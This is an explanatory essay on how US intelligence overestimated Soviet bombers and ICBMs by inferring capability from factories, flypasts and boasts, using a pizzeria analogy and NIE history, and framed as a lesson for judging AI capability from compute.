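# Overestimating weapons from factories and purchases: the bomber gap, the missile gap, Iraq's aluminum tubes, and the lesson for AI

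## What does it mean to infer a weapon from a factory or a purchase?

Governments want to know how many weapons a rival has and how many it will have in a few years. Rivals keep this secret, so intelligence agencies try to work it out from what they can observe from outside, such as the floor space of a factory, the rate at which goods leave it, an order for a special metal, or a new railway spur to a building site. A production or purchase sign is evidence of this kind, about making or buying things, from which an analyst infers a capability. A capability is what a state or a company can do now, with working systems in the field.

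US agencies have drawn such inferences since the beginning of the Cold War, and three of them were badly wrong. In the mid-1950s the agencies expected the Soviet Union to build far more heavy bombers than it did (the "bomber gap"). A few years later they made a similar mistake about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another (the "missile gap"). In 2002 most of them judged that aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were parts for machines that enrich uranium, a step towards a nuclear bomb.

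The question has returned with artificial intelligence. Developers train and run advanced AI systems on large numbers of specialised chips in data centers, and outsiders can often count the chips or photograph the buildings before they can test the systems. They use the chips to estimate compute, the computing work available to a developer, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). They then infer a capability from the compute, sometimes without any demonstrated capability (performance observed in tests or in use) to check it against.

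### Why analysts count factories

Analysts infer weapons from factories and purchases mainly to gain time. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies, estimated that a Soviet missile launching complex took 18 to 24 months to bring to readiness. It also noted that US intelligence often needed a year, and sometimes two, after work began to learn the scale of a large Soviet construction program. An analyst who waits for finished weapons therefore gives policymakers very little notice, and responses such as more bombers or better air defenses also take years to build.

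A large factory is also harder to hide than a plan, because it needs workers, power, raw materials and a railway. But it can still be hidden. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history that introduces a set of declassified estimates, describes the Soviet bases, weapons and military industry of the 1950s as almost invisible to the West except on occasions that the Soviet authorities controlled, such as the annual May Day parade. Analysts therefore saw partly what those authorities chose to show them.

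The 1961 estimate acknowledged that it lacked conclusive evidence of missiles in the field, so it relied on evidence of testing, production and troop training, which have to happen before deployment or alongside it. Missiles must be built before they can be deployed, so good evidence that nobody is building them is strong evidence against a missile force. Evidence of production proves much less about whether such a force exists. The estimate also judged that once a production line was running well, the speed of launch site construction, rather than factory output, determined how fast a force could grow.

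### The inference chain

Suppose Rosa runs a pizzeria and sees workmen carry two large ovens into the empty shop across the street. How many pizzas will the new shop sell on a Friday night?

She finds the oven in a catalogue, which lists a rate of forty pizzas an hour. She concludes that with two ovens the shop will make four hundred pizzas in a five-hour Friday evening. She also supposes that it will sell them all and that they will be as good as hers.

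On Friday, the owner keeps one oven as a spare. His only cook gets twenty pizzas an hour out of the other, and the shop opens for three hours. That makes sixty pizzas, of which he sells fifty. Rosa's estimate was eight times too high, though none of her assumptions was silly. She assumed twice as many ovens in use, twice the pace and two extra hours, and she overlooked the ten unsold pizzas. These errors multiplied. They all raised her estimate because, wherever she knew nothing about the owner, she assumed the equipment would run at full capacity. She could also have guessed too low, if he had a second kitchen that she had never seen.

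An inference chain is the series of steps from a sign to a capability. The chain for bombers and missiles has the same steps as the one for pizzas, and each step requires an assumption.

| Link | The question | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | What did someone observe, and how many? | The identification is right, and nobody has counted one object twice |
| Capacity | How many could the plant make at its full rate? | The plant makes this item, and works much as a similar plant at home would |
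| Output | How many does it make? | It has the workers, the materials and the orders, and the leadership wants that many |
| Deployment | How many reach military units that can use them? | Tests and spares take few of them, and bases, crews and fuel are ready |
| Performance | What can the deployed ones do? | Range, accuracy and reliability match the estimate |

A forecast of a rival's weapons depends partly on what its leaders want, which no camera can record. The CIA history reprints a 1956 estimate of Soviet forces for attacking the United States, whose foreword explains that current evidence was incomplete, so the drafters relied in part on their own judgment of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They described forces that the Soviet Union could acquire and, in their view, was likely to acquire by 1959, but added that they could not say "with confidence" that it would have them.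 Such forecasts are also hard to grade afterwards, because if the leaders change their minds, a forecast can turn out far too high even though the analysts read the factory correctly.

*Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA office that drafted the national estimates, uses an airfield to show how certainty falls as an analyst moves from what has been observed to what the other side may do. In Kent's example, a briefing officer first reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which an aircraft has photographed. He then calls it "almost certainly" a military airfield because of the parked aircraft and support buildings, which Kent reckons make about 90 percent of the case. Finally, he says that the other side could lengthen the runways and turn the field into a staging base for its strategic forces, and that sooner or later it probably will.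 He has almost no evidence for this last statement, and there may be none to find, because the other side may not have decided yet. Kent wanted the wording of an estimate to show readers which kind of statement they were reading.

### How the agencies write it down

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a question of national security, and their most formal product. General Walter Bedell Smith introduced NIEs after he became Director of Central Intelligence in October 1950. The Director ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies. *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (Kent, 1976) gives an insider's account of the procedure in its first two decades. Kent's office circulated terms of reference, which set out the questions. The agencies sent in contributions, the office wrote a draft, and the agencies' representatives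 argued over it. The Director then chaired a meeting of the agency heads to approve the final text.

The findings were the Director's. The agency heads could not outvote him, even unanimously, and he could not make them concur. A head who disagreed could state his own view in a footnote, called a footnote dissent. Smith told his colleagues that he would be willing to publish an estimate from which they all dissented, though he did not want to.

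Dissenters had a good deal of freedom in their footnotes, which could run to hundreds of words, but custom barred them from writing "I told you so" or questioning the majority's sanity. Kent thought the practice was worth the trouble. The military services often read the same evidence very differently, and the drafters learned from these disagreements. An intelligence chief whose view was in print also had less reason to take it privately to his superiors. Kent admitted that some footnotes were self-serving.

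The main text can have the same fault. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 briefing for members of Congress, warns that agency perspectives can shape the conclusions, for instance when a judgment about a threat bears on the size of America's own forces. A reader of an estimate with a footnote therefore has to judge which side knows the subject better and whether either has a stake in the answer.

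A 2004 reform placed a Director of National Intelligence above the agencies. Since then, the National Intelligence Council, made up of senior analysts and outside experts, has produced the estimates for the director's office. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, the steps have changed little, and agencies can still record alternative views. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, the agencies' representatives go through the text line by line and attach a level of confidence to each key judgment.

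Those labels address an old problem. In 1951 an estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". An official at the State Department asked Kent what odds that meant, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which was much higher than the official had supposed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, and their figures ranged from about 20 to about 80 percent. He later proposed a scale on which "almost certain" meant roughly 93 percent and "probable" 75, but he never got the agencies to adopt it as a fixed vocabulary.

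The agencies themselves came into being piecemeal. James Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, a history from National Intelligence University, traces the growth from the 1947 law that created the CIA through years of quarrels over budgets and territory. Five of them matter most for the bombers, the missiles and the tubes:

- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) housed the drafting of the early estimates and had analysts of its own.
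- Air Force intelligence worked for the service that flew America's long-range bombers.
- The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) is a small office of analysts who serve diplomats and have no weapons program to defend.
- The Department of Energy (DOE) inherited the nuclear work of the old Atomic Energy Commission and oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has specialists in uranium enrichment.
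- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which dates from 1961, was the Pentagon's attempt to put military intelligence under one roof.

The attempt only half succeeded. Kent recounts that the intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force lost their formal seats on the board that cleared the estimates, but kept the right to attend and dissent. He was glad they kept it, because he had feared that the DIA would become his office's only source of knowledge in the Pentagon.

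### False alarms and missed warnings

A false alarm is a judgment that a capability or program exists when it does not, or that it is far larger than it is. If Rosa borrows money to fight a rival who sells only fifty pizzas, she has acted on a false alarm. A missed warning is a judgment that a capability or program is absent or small when it is real or large. An analyst can always reduce the risk of one error by accepting more risk of the other, for example by treating every oven as a threat to avoid missing a pizzeria.

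Judging a sign well requires two quantities, the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is how often the feared program exists in comparable cases, before the analyst considers the new sign. If nearly every new food shop in Rosa's town has turned out to be a bakery, she should start out doubting that this one is a pizzeria. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the feared program exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the program does not exist. A baker needs a big oven as much as a pizza cook does, so the oven is hardly evidence of a pizzeria. A pallet of flat square cardboard boxes would be much stronger evidence. Analysts go wrong when they consider only whether a sign fits the program they fear, and not how well it fits other explanations.

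The oven is a dual-use item, meaning that it has an innocent or conventional use as well as the feared one. In arms control, strong alloys and precise machine tools are dual-use items. The ordinary use may itself be military, because the same metal may suit both a conventional weapon and a nuclear program.

Base rates are hard to get in intelligence work. In 1955 the agency heads told Kent's office to compare old estimates with what had since happened, and over almost three years it reviewed more than a hundred. The reviews worked fairly well for things that can be measured, such as the date a new weapon entered service. Kent wrote that the rest could too often be checked only against "just another estimate". The agencies let the reviews lapse in 1958, so they had no long record of how often a given kind of evidence had led them to the right conclusion.

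### Counting too many, and mistaking what a thing is

Rosa made an error of counting when she estimated four hundred pizzas. The shop was a pizzeria, but it made fewer pizzas than she expected. The bomber and missile gaps were the same kind of error, since the Soviet Union did build heavy bombers and ICBMs. This kind of error can enter at any link in the chain, and it usually shrinks as observation improves. If Rosa had seen the idle oven in the kitchen, she could have halved her estimate without changing her mind about anything else.

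Now suppose that the shop is a bakery. Rosa may be right about the number of ovens, their size and the hours they run, but the shop makes no pizza. Her error is about what the ovens are for. The aluminum tubes are a case of this kind, because the tubes were real and the dispute was about their purpose. Since the mistake is in the first link, careful work on the later links cannot fix it. Counting more ovens does not help either, because a bakery makes no pizza however many ovens it has. It can help to have people who know both trades study the item closely, including its dimensions, its finish and who else buys it.

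## How did a few bombers over Moscow become a forecast of hundreds?

In 1953 an American military attaché saw a large, unfamiliar jet at Ramenskoye airfield, south of Moscow. It was the Myasishchev M-4, a four-engine bomber that NATO named the Bison. It looked like the Soviet counterpart of the B-52, the heavy jet bomber that American factories were just starting to build. According to the CIA's 1992 history of the U-2 spy plane, photographs of the Bison at the 1954 May Day air show had an enormous effect on US intelligence. The Soviets had based several earlier aircraft on American or British designs, but they designed the Bison themselves.

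American analysts knew little about the Soviet Union. In 1953 their best photographs of the Soviet interior were ones the German air force had taken during the Second World War, which showed nothing east of the Urals. The analysts had also been embarrassed in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb nearly three years before American experts expected one.

Past Soviet practice suggested that a fleet of hundreds of heavy bombers was unlikely. The Soviet air force had shown little interest in heavy bombers before the war, and in the early 1950s it had only medium ones: the Bull, a propeller-driven copy of the American B-29, and then the Badger, a twin-engine jet. Both could reach North America only on one-way missions.

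The agencies assumed that the Soviets would follow the American path, from the B-29 copy through a giant propeller bomber to a heavy jet, with mass production by the end of the decade. In 1954 they forecast about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. A year later they expected the new aircraft sooner. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (17 May 1955), a joint estimate, has jet heavy bombers entering Soviet service that year. It also mentions large turboprop aircraft, which the agencies thought were probably heavy bombers too. They were right about both types but did not know how many the Soviets would build.

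### Ten aircraft, counted as forty

In the summer of 1955, the Soviet air force held its annual Aviation Day display. According to the CIA history that reprints the declassified estimates, the same ten Bison bombers seem to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers concluded that there were at least 20. Because only part of a fleet is fit to fly on a given day, analysts reasoned that the Soviets could have up to 40.

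The error of a factor of four therefore arose in two equal steps:

10 real aircraft × 2 (the same aircraft counted again) × 2 (the aircraft seen taken for half the fleet) = 40

Counting aircraft twice was a mistake of observation, but the allowance for serviceability would have doubled even a correct count of ten Bisons to 20. The allowance is normally good practice, because every air force has some aircraft under repair. For this special occasion, though, the Soviets probably flew every Bison they had built.

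The CIA's historians took this account from a book by Lawrence Freedman, so it is a later reconstruction, not the analysts' own worksheet. The CIA history of the U-2 describes reported sightings of more than 30 Bisons in the spring and summer of 1955, all of them the same ten aircraft making several passes. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), Michael Krepon writes that ten aircraft, a mix of Bisons and the new turboprop Bears, passed six times, so observers saw 60. Another common version gives 28. Krepon's mix is doubtful, since according to the CIA history the Soviets showed only three Bears that July, the first seen in the West. The versions agree that there were about ten real aircraft. The "at least 20" in the CIA's account is the lowest count, and only that account explains how analysts went from the number of aircraft seen to the number the Soviets owned.

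The Soviet authorities may well have meant to mislead. The agencies took that possibility seriously enough to look for deception elsewhere too. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* lists five important US estimates that its drafters had checked for signs of deception, starting with Soviet heavy bomber strength.

### From a count to a production rate

To turn a count of aircraft into a forecast, an analyst has to estimate how fast the factory is building them and how long it will continue. According to the CIA history, the sudden appearance of so many Bisons suggested a crash program, and estimates of Soviet production rose quickly. The three Bears reinforced that impression because they too seemed to come from a production line.

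If analysts estimate the production rate from the number of bombers already built, counting four times too many makes the forecast four times too high. Suppose, to use round figures, that the Soviets had needed about a year to build the Bisons they had in mid-1955. If they had 40, the factory was making 40 a year, and four more years at that rate would bring the total to 200 by mid-1959. If they had only 10, the factory was making 10 a year, and the total would be 50.

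In March 1956, US intelligence agencies approved NIE 11-56, a joint estimate of Soviet forces for attacking the United States. It estimated that Soviet bomber units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears on 1 January 1956. It forecast that the Soviet Union would produce about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears through mid-1959, and would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in operational units by then.

To go from 40 Bisons to 700 in three and a half years, Soviet factories would have had to build almost 190 a year, nearly five times the rate in the example. The miscount at the air show cannot explain a forecast that high, because even the inflated count of 40, carried forward at a steady rate, gives only about 200 of the 700 Bisons. The other 500 depend on the assumption that production was about to accelerate.

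### What Soviet leaders were supposed to want

The assumption came from a view of Soviet intentions. NIE 11-56 acknowledged in its foreword that it had filled gaps in the evidence with "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". It judged that Soviet leaders would think it essential to be able to strike American nuclear forces. It expected that they would have more and more missiles but would still have to rely mainly on aircraft for long-range attacks through 1959, and would therefore put a substantial effort into building long-range bombers.

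This argument is reasonable, and the drafters believed that much current evidence supported it. But it is about what Americans thought the Soviet Union needed, and it contains no information about any factory. People who believe strongly enough that a rival needs a weapon can find almost any production figure for it plausible.

The drafters in effect estimated how many aircraft Soviet bomber units would hold, then assumed that half would be heavy bombers. In January 1956 they credited Soviet Long-Range Aviation, the branch that flew these bombers, with 1,145 aircraft, two-thirds of them old Bulls. They saw no sign that the Soviets were disbanding units, so they used the existing strength as their starting point. They expected the units to fill up towards their authorized size, and they assumed that new types would replace every Bull by mid-1959. This gave a force of 1,400 bombers, made up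 of 700 Badgers and 700 heavy bombers (400 Bisons and 300 Bears).

The drafters were roughly right about the size of the Soviet bomber force. By mid-1957 the agencies believed that it had grown to about 1,500 aircraft. But about 850 were Badgers, already more than the drafters had expected for 1959, and another 550 were Bulls that the Soviets had not retired. The Soviet leadership did want a big bomber force, but it was content to fill it with cheaper aircraft of shorter range.

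The later steps in the estimate rested on similar assumptions. The drafters noted that the home bases would probably need more airfields and longer runways to handle 700 heavy bombers, but they had evidence of only some runway work. They thought the Soviet Union could have a substantial in-flight refueling capability by 1959, though they had no evidence that it had moved beyond experiments. On that basis, they calculated that the Soviet Union could launch about 815 bombers at the United States in mid-1959 and that 640 could reach their target areas, including 415 Bisons and Bears on two-way missions. A reader could not easily tell from these figures how few aircraft anyone had seen.

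The drafters listed developments that could prove them wrong, including a Soviet decision to concentrate on missiles, which is close to what happened. According to the CIA history, the Soviets seem never to have been satisfied with the Bison, and by the late 1950s, if not earlier, they had decided to put their effort into ICBMs.

The table compares the forecasts for mid-1959 with the outcome. It lists the two aircraft separately where the figures allow, because a number for "heavy bombers" may cover Bisons alone or both types, and may include tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight.

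| Estimate | Bisons | Bears | All heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 (1954) | About 100 jet heavy bombers | Outside this figure | No combined figure |
| NIE 11-56 (March 1956) | 400 in units | 300 in units | 700 in units |
| NIE 11-4-57 (November 1957) | Not separated | Not separated | 250–450, with tankers |
| NIE 11-4-58 (1958) | Not separated | Not separated | 100–150, with tankers |
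| Outcome | Fewer than 100 ever built | About 100 kept in bomber service | Roughly 200 at most |

The figures in the last row come from the CIA history. Other published totals for the Bison run from 93 to about 125, and the Soviet navy also received Bears for reconnaissance and for hunting submarines. The 1956 forecast of 700 Bisons produced was more than seven times the CIA's figure, and the forecast of 300 Bears in units was about three times the CIA's figure.

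The 1954 forecast was much more accurate than the 1956 one, although it rested on less evidence. This was partly luck, because analysts in 1954 expected mass production to start later and did not foresee that the Soviets would lose interest in the bombers. But they also had not yet seen the flypasts, so they had no reason to believe in a crash program.

### The Air Force and the Senate

The Air Force gave the most alarming public version. Early in 1956 its chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Soviet Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s. The CIA history of the U-2 quotes him as saying the Soviets could keep this lead for some time "if they keep on the production curve we are now predicting". The curve was therefore an American forecast, and nobody had observed production at those rates.

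Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, then held three months of hearings on airpower. The hearings concluded, according to Arms Control Wonk's summary, that the Soviet Union had more B-52-class bombers than the United States and would gain strategic superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that the Soviets would be stronger from 1958 on and might feel that they should attack. NIE 11-56 had expressed a lack of confidence in its own figures for 1959, but the hearings reflected little of that doubt.

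The Air Force had a stake in the estimate because it flew the bombers and had wanted more of them for years. In 1948, long before anyone had seen a Bison, a presidential commission on air policy called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable. But institutional interest cannot explain the whole error, because the intelligence chiefs of the Army, the Navy and the State Department all concurred in NIE 11-56, and none of them stood to gain any B-52s.

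### What the U-2 photographed

President Eisenhower feared that flying spy planes over the Soviet Union could start a war. According to the CIA history, he approved the flights mainly to confirm or disprove the claims about Soviet bombers and missiles. The first flight over Soviet territory, on 4 July 1956, passed over several major airfields so that the CIA could look for Bisons. The next day another U-2 photographed the Fili plant in Moscow, where the Soviets built the Bisons, and the airfield at Ramenskoye, where they tested them.

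By 10 July the U-2s had photographed nine long-range bomber bases. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, an excerpt from the agency's U-2 history, reports no Bisons at any of them. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. Photo interpreters worked on the film until the end of August, and according to the agency, their results ended the argument about Soviet bomber strength.

That verdict is too strong. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* cautions that empty bases alone did not settle whether the Soviets were producing the aircraft. NIE 11-56 had counted about 25 home bases for long-range bombers, so the nine photographed were roughly a third of the total. If 100 Bisons had been parked at just three of the 25, photographs of nine bases chosen at random would have missed all of them about one time in four.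 The photographs were good evidence against a large force spread over many bases, but showing that no large force existed also required evidence from the factory.

The CIA's histories and the estimates do not support a widely repeated account in which a U-2 photograph caused the bomber gap. In that account, a flight on 9 July 1956 photographed 30 Bisons at a single airfield near Leningrad, and analysts multiplied 30 by the number of Soviet bomber bases and raised their estimate. But in March 1956, four months before the first U-2 flight over Soviet territory, the agencies had already forecast 700 heavy bombers, and their forecast of November 1957 was lower. The photograph may still be genuine. The CIA's claim covers only the nine bases, so 30 Bisons could have been at another airfield.

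In November 1956 the CIA began to issue lower figures for Bison production, based on the photographs, but it could not reveal its source. Some members of Congress, who did not know that the U-2 existed, suggested that someone had inflated the old figures to get the Air Force more money, or that the White House had ordered lower ones to hold spending down.

Secrecy also hindered analysis inside the CIA. Its security office let only people in particular jobs see the photographs, and it kept U-2 information out of the agency's publications. According to the CIA's own account, many analysts never saw material that would have greatly helped them.

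### A forecast that outlived its evidence

The forecast of Soviet heavy bombers fell more slowly than the count of existing ones. In May 1957, officials were considering whether to correct the heavy bomber figure before the next regular estimate, judging by the title of CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). That next estimate, NIE 11-4-57, appeared in November and is reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. By then the agencies had what the estimate called "unusually good evidence" on the one plant known to be building Bisons. That evidence indicated a total of 65 Bisons by mid-1957. Weaker evidence suggested about 50 Bears.

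On these figures, about 50 Bisons and 40 Bears would have been available to bomber units. The drafters acknowledged that, if so, production of both had fallen short of the previous year's estimate. But they also had some evidence that units might hold as many as 90 Bisons and 60 Bears, so they printed a range of 90 to 150 heavy bombers for mid-1957. The low end rested mostly on the known factory, but the higher Bison figure required a second plant, and the drafters wrote that they had almost no evidence for one.

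They then forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by mid-1960. Even going from the top of the first range, 150, to the bottom of the second, 400, would have required 250 more aircraft in three years. The two programs together had produced about 115 up to then.

The same pages contain a good explanation of the shortfall. The drafters thought Soviet planners had probably chosen a modest heavy bomber program, because a large one was expensive and general war seemed unlikely for some years. The Badgers could serve in an emergency until better weapons arrived. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been saying much the same in public, including in the Soviet press. The drafters thought his remarks might mean that heavy bombers were losing priority, but they could not rule out that he was trying to belittle the American bomber force. They considered Soviet policy "still shrouded in doubt"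 and kept a forecast that assumed a large program.

Several intelligence chiefs dissented in footnotes:

- The Air Force chief thought the estimate too low. He argued that the Soviets would regard a more substantial force as essential. All of the 400 to 600 aircraft would therefore be bombers, he wrote, with another 300 to 500 tankers by mid-1961.
- The Army and Joint Staff chiefs thought the projection contradicted the evidence. Earlier estimates had predicted a large program that never developed, and even the lower figures required an increase in production that nobody could yet see.
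- The Navy's chief expected numbers near the bottom of the range through mid-1958.

The Army and the Joint Staff were right. The Army competed with the Air Force for money, so it may have had its own reasons for doubting a threat that justified more bombers. But its footnote was the better argument, because readers could check the production record behind it. The Air Force argued from what the Soviets ought to want, which no photograph of a factory could have refuted.

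In 1958 the agencies lowered their forecast. A National Archives list of estimates shows two special studies of the Soviet bomber force that year, in March and June, before the next annual review. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* compares the 1957 and 1958 forecasts. The president's son wrote it for his boss, Andrew Goodpaster, the White House staff secretary. The forecast for 1960 had dropped from 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers to 100–200. The drafters now believed that the Soviets had probably decided, within the previous year or so, against a rapid buildup with their existing models.

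They still expected 200 to 300 bombers by 1962. Western analysts kept believing that the Soviets would want a more modern heavy bomber, and according to the CIA history, one eventually appeared in the mid-1980s.

### What the scare did to American bomber production

The United States built more than 2,000 B-47s, its first jet medium bomber, and almost 750 B-52s. American planners had chosen both aircraft for their own reasons, and the Air Force would have had a large jet bomber force even if the Soviets had never built a Bison. The B-47 entered service in 1953, the year the attaché saw a single Bison. The B-52 was going into production at about the same time, two years before the flypasts of 1955. Popular accounts are therefore wrong when they present the whole fleet as a response to imaginary Soviet bombers.

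The scare increased pressure to build more B-52s and to build them sooner. It is hard to say how many of the B-52s eventually built were due to the scare, because many of the people pushing for more had already wanted a bigger fleet. At least some of that pressure failed. According to the CIA, U-2 photographs allowed the White House to turn down Air Force requests for additional B-52s to "catch up" with the Soviets.

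Concern about the Bison had also helped bring about the U-2, the aircraft that took those photographs. In March 1954, when the Americans knew of only a few Bisons, Eisenhower told a group of science advisers about the new bomber and his fear of a surprise attack. According to the CIA history, that meeting led to a panel of scientists under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and one of the panel's working groups gave crucial backing to the U-2's design.

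## Why did the missile gap estimates run so far ahead of the missiles?

Early in 1960, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the middle of 1961, but it had only four by then. The agencies had good evidence that the Soviets were testing an ICBM but almost none that they were producing it in quantity, and no analyst had seen a factory making it. They therefore assumed a level of output and projected from it. They based that assumption partly on Nikita Khrushchev's public claims that Soviet factories had begun mass production.

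Analysts had better evidence for the bombers than for the missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on how CIA economists studied the production of Bison bombers. They read the tail numbers of the planes at a known plant in Moscow and worked out that it built them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. Analysts could not do the same for a missile whose factory they had not found.

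The scare began with a real flight of an ICBM, later called the SS-6 by Americans, which the Soviet Union announced in August 1957. That autumn the Soviets also launched the first two artificial satellites. In December the agencies issued a special estimate, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which defined a "substantial" capability as 500 ICBMs at completed launch sites with trained units. The definition was admittedly arbitrary, but the estimate still gave a timetable for meeting it. The Soviets could have 100 ICBMs about a year after fielding their first ten, and 500 within two or at most three years. A summary, CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, dates the 500-missile force to between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

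Kaplan argues that the figure of 500 ICBMs came from earlier calculations that the Soviets could have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s, and that Air Force analysts in effect reused the bomber number for missiles. But 500 is also the sort of round number that people choose when they have no evidence.

### A boast accepted as fact

On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He had boasted before, but this time the White House and Congress wanted to know whether it was true. Two CIA officials had to answer them, according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history from the early 1970s. Roland Inlow ran the branch that studied guided missiles, and Edward Proctor ran the division above it. Inlow's branch had reported that winter that there was little new evidence on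 the ICBM. He asked the CIA's specialists in foreign broadcasts to analyze the Soviet claims, and in June 1959 he and Proctor wrote a paper assessing that analysis. They accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

Khrushchev's claim that his factories were turning out ICBMs should barely have changed anyone's mind. A leader with hardly any missiles would have had at least as much reason to say this to frighten his rivals as a leader who was producing many, so the likelihood ratio was close to one.

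Fourteen months later, in August 1960, the agencies judged that series production, the planned manufacture of missiles of one type, had probably begun early in 1959. But CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (NIE 11-8-60) acknowledged that they still had "no direct evidence of the present or planned future rate of production". The Army's intelligence chief disputed even the starting date. He saw no evidence that the Soviets had built more ICBMs than their test program needed.

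The estimate of June 1961, NIE 11-8-61, shows how an analyst could get from no evidence to a large number. CIA analysts and their colleagues thought that the city of Kuybyshev was the likeliest place for the work, but they could not say which plant was doing it. They supposed one large factory that started early in 1959 and took about 18 months to reach a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month. If its output rose steadily, the sum goes like this:

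- First 18 months, at half the peak rate on average: 90 to 135 missiles
- Next 12 months, at the peak rate: 120 to 180 missiles
- Total by mid-1961: 210 to 315 missiles

The drafters estimated a total of 200 to 300 missiles. They set some aside for tests, space launches and other uses, which left 125 to 200 for the armed forces. They warned that the true number could be larger or smaller, because their estimate of the peak production rate might be wrong and there might be more than one factory.

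### One plant or two

The most important of the missile gap estimates was NIE 11-8-59, which the agencies approved on 9 February 1960. Its conclusions survive as CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. For the first time, the agencies measured the Soviet force mainly by its launchers. Launchers are a better measure of what a country can do because a missile in a warehouse cannot be fired, while a launcher comes with fuel storage, guidance equipment, checkout buildings and housing. For mid-1961, the agencies forecast 140 to 200 launchers but 175 to 270 missiles.

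Parkinson and Potter report that the drafters based the low end of their projections on the output of one plant and the high end on the output of two. The drafters were therefore unsure how many factories were at work, but they assumed that at least one was working hard. Their range did not allow for the Soviets deciding to build very few missiles of this type. The table shows Parkinson and Potter's comparison of the forecasts with the number of launchers that CIA analysts established later in the 1960s.

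| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by the intelligence community | Forecast by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1960 | None listed | 10 | 10 |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The intelligence community's forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 and about four to five times too high for mid-1963. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 was seven times too high. The error shrank because the Soviets began deploying ICBMs in 1962, though most were a newer missile than the one in the forecast.

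The agencies disagreed surprisingly little about 1961. The Army and Navy expected about 140 launchers, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned towards 200. All of them thought more than 200 was unlikely, and none argued for a figure close to four.

### The signs that pointed to a small force

The first sign that the estimates were too high was the small number of Soviet missile tests. According to Kaplan, the Soviets had fired only six ICBMs by the summer of 1958, and then they paused testing. That August, Colonel Thomas Lanphier told Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, that Dulles's staff had undercounted and that the real number was much higher. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, and he had influence with Senator Symington. He argued that a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, so if the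 Soviets had tested only six, they could not be close to fielding hundreds. Dulles had the claim checked. The reviewers found nothing to support it and suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

Lanphier had the number of tests wrong, but he had noticed a real contradiction. If six was correct, the forecast had to be wrong. Dulles's staff slowly reached that conclusion over the following months.

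In August 1959 Dulles called in the Hyland panel, a group of engineers, scientists and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. At its previous meeting, in November 1958, when the count of Soviet ICBM tests stood at ten, the panel had expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959. Parkinson and Potter put the actual number at 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, whereas the agencies had earlier suspected a crash program.

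This inference was sound, but the panel used it only to push back the date, not to reduce the size of the force. It still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles in operation by late 1962, close to the number the agencies had picked arbitrarily in 1957. The State Department volume of documents includes an update to a 1959 estimate that also describes the testing as orderly rather than "crash" and contains an admission that nobody could say exactly when the first few missiles had become operational.

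In the spring of 1960 a working group from several agencies reviewed about 95 places where the Soviets might be deploying ICBMs and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It rated none of the others "probable" and four "possible". Twelve were undetermined, and about 78 were doubtful or negative. The Air Force kept its own list of suspected sites and had briefed the heads of the other agencies from it without giving the data to the committee in charge of the review. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand the list from his own service.

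Proctor and Inlow also used what American contractors told them about deploying missiles in the United States to work out what outside observers should see if the Soviets were building a force of 500 missiles. Inlow calculated that building it on the forecast schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers and a great many factories. The analysts saw no sign of an effort on that scale.

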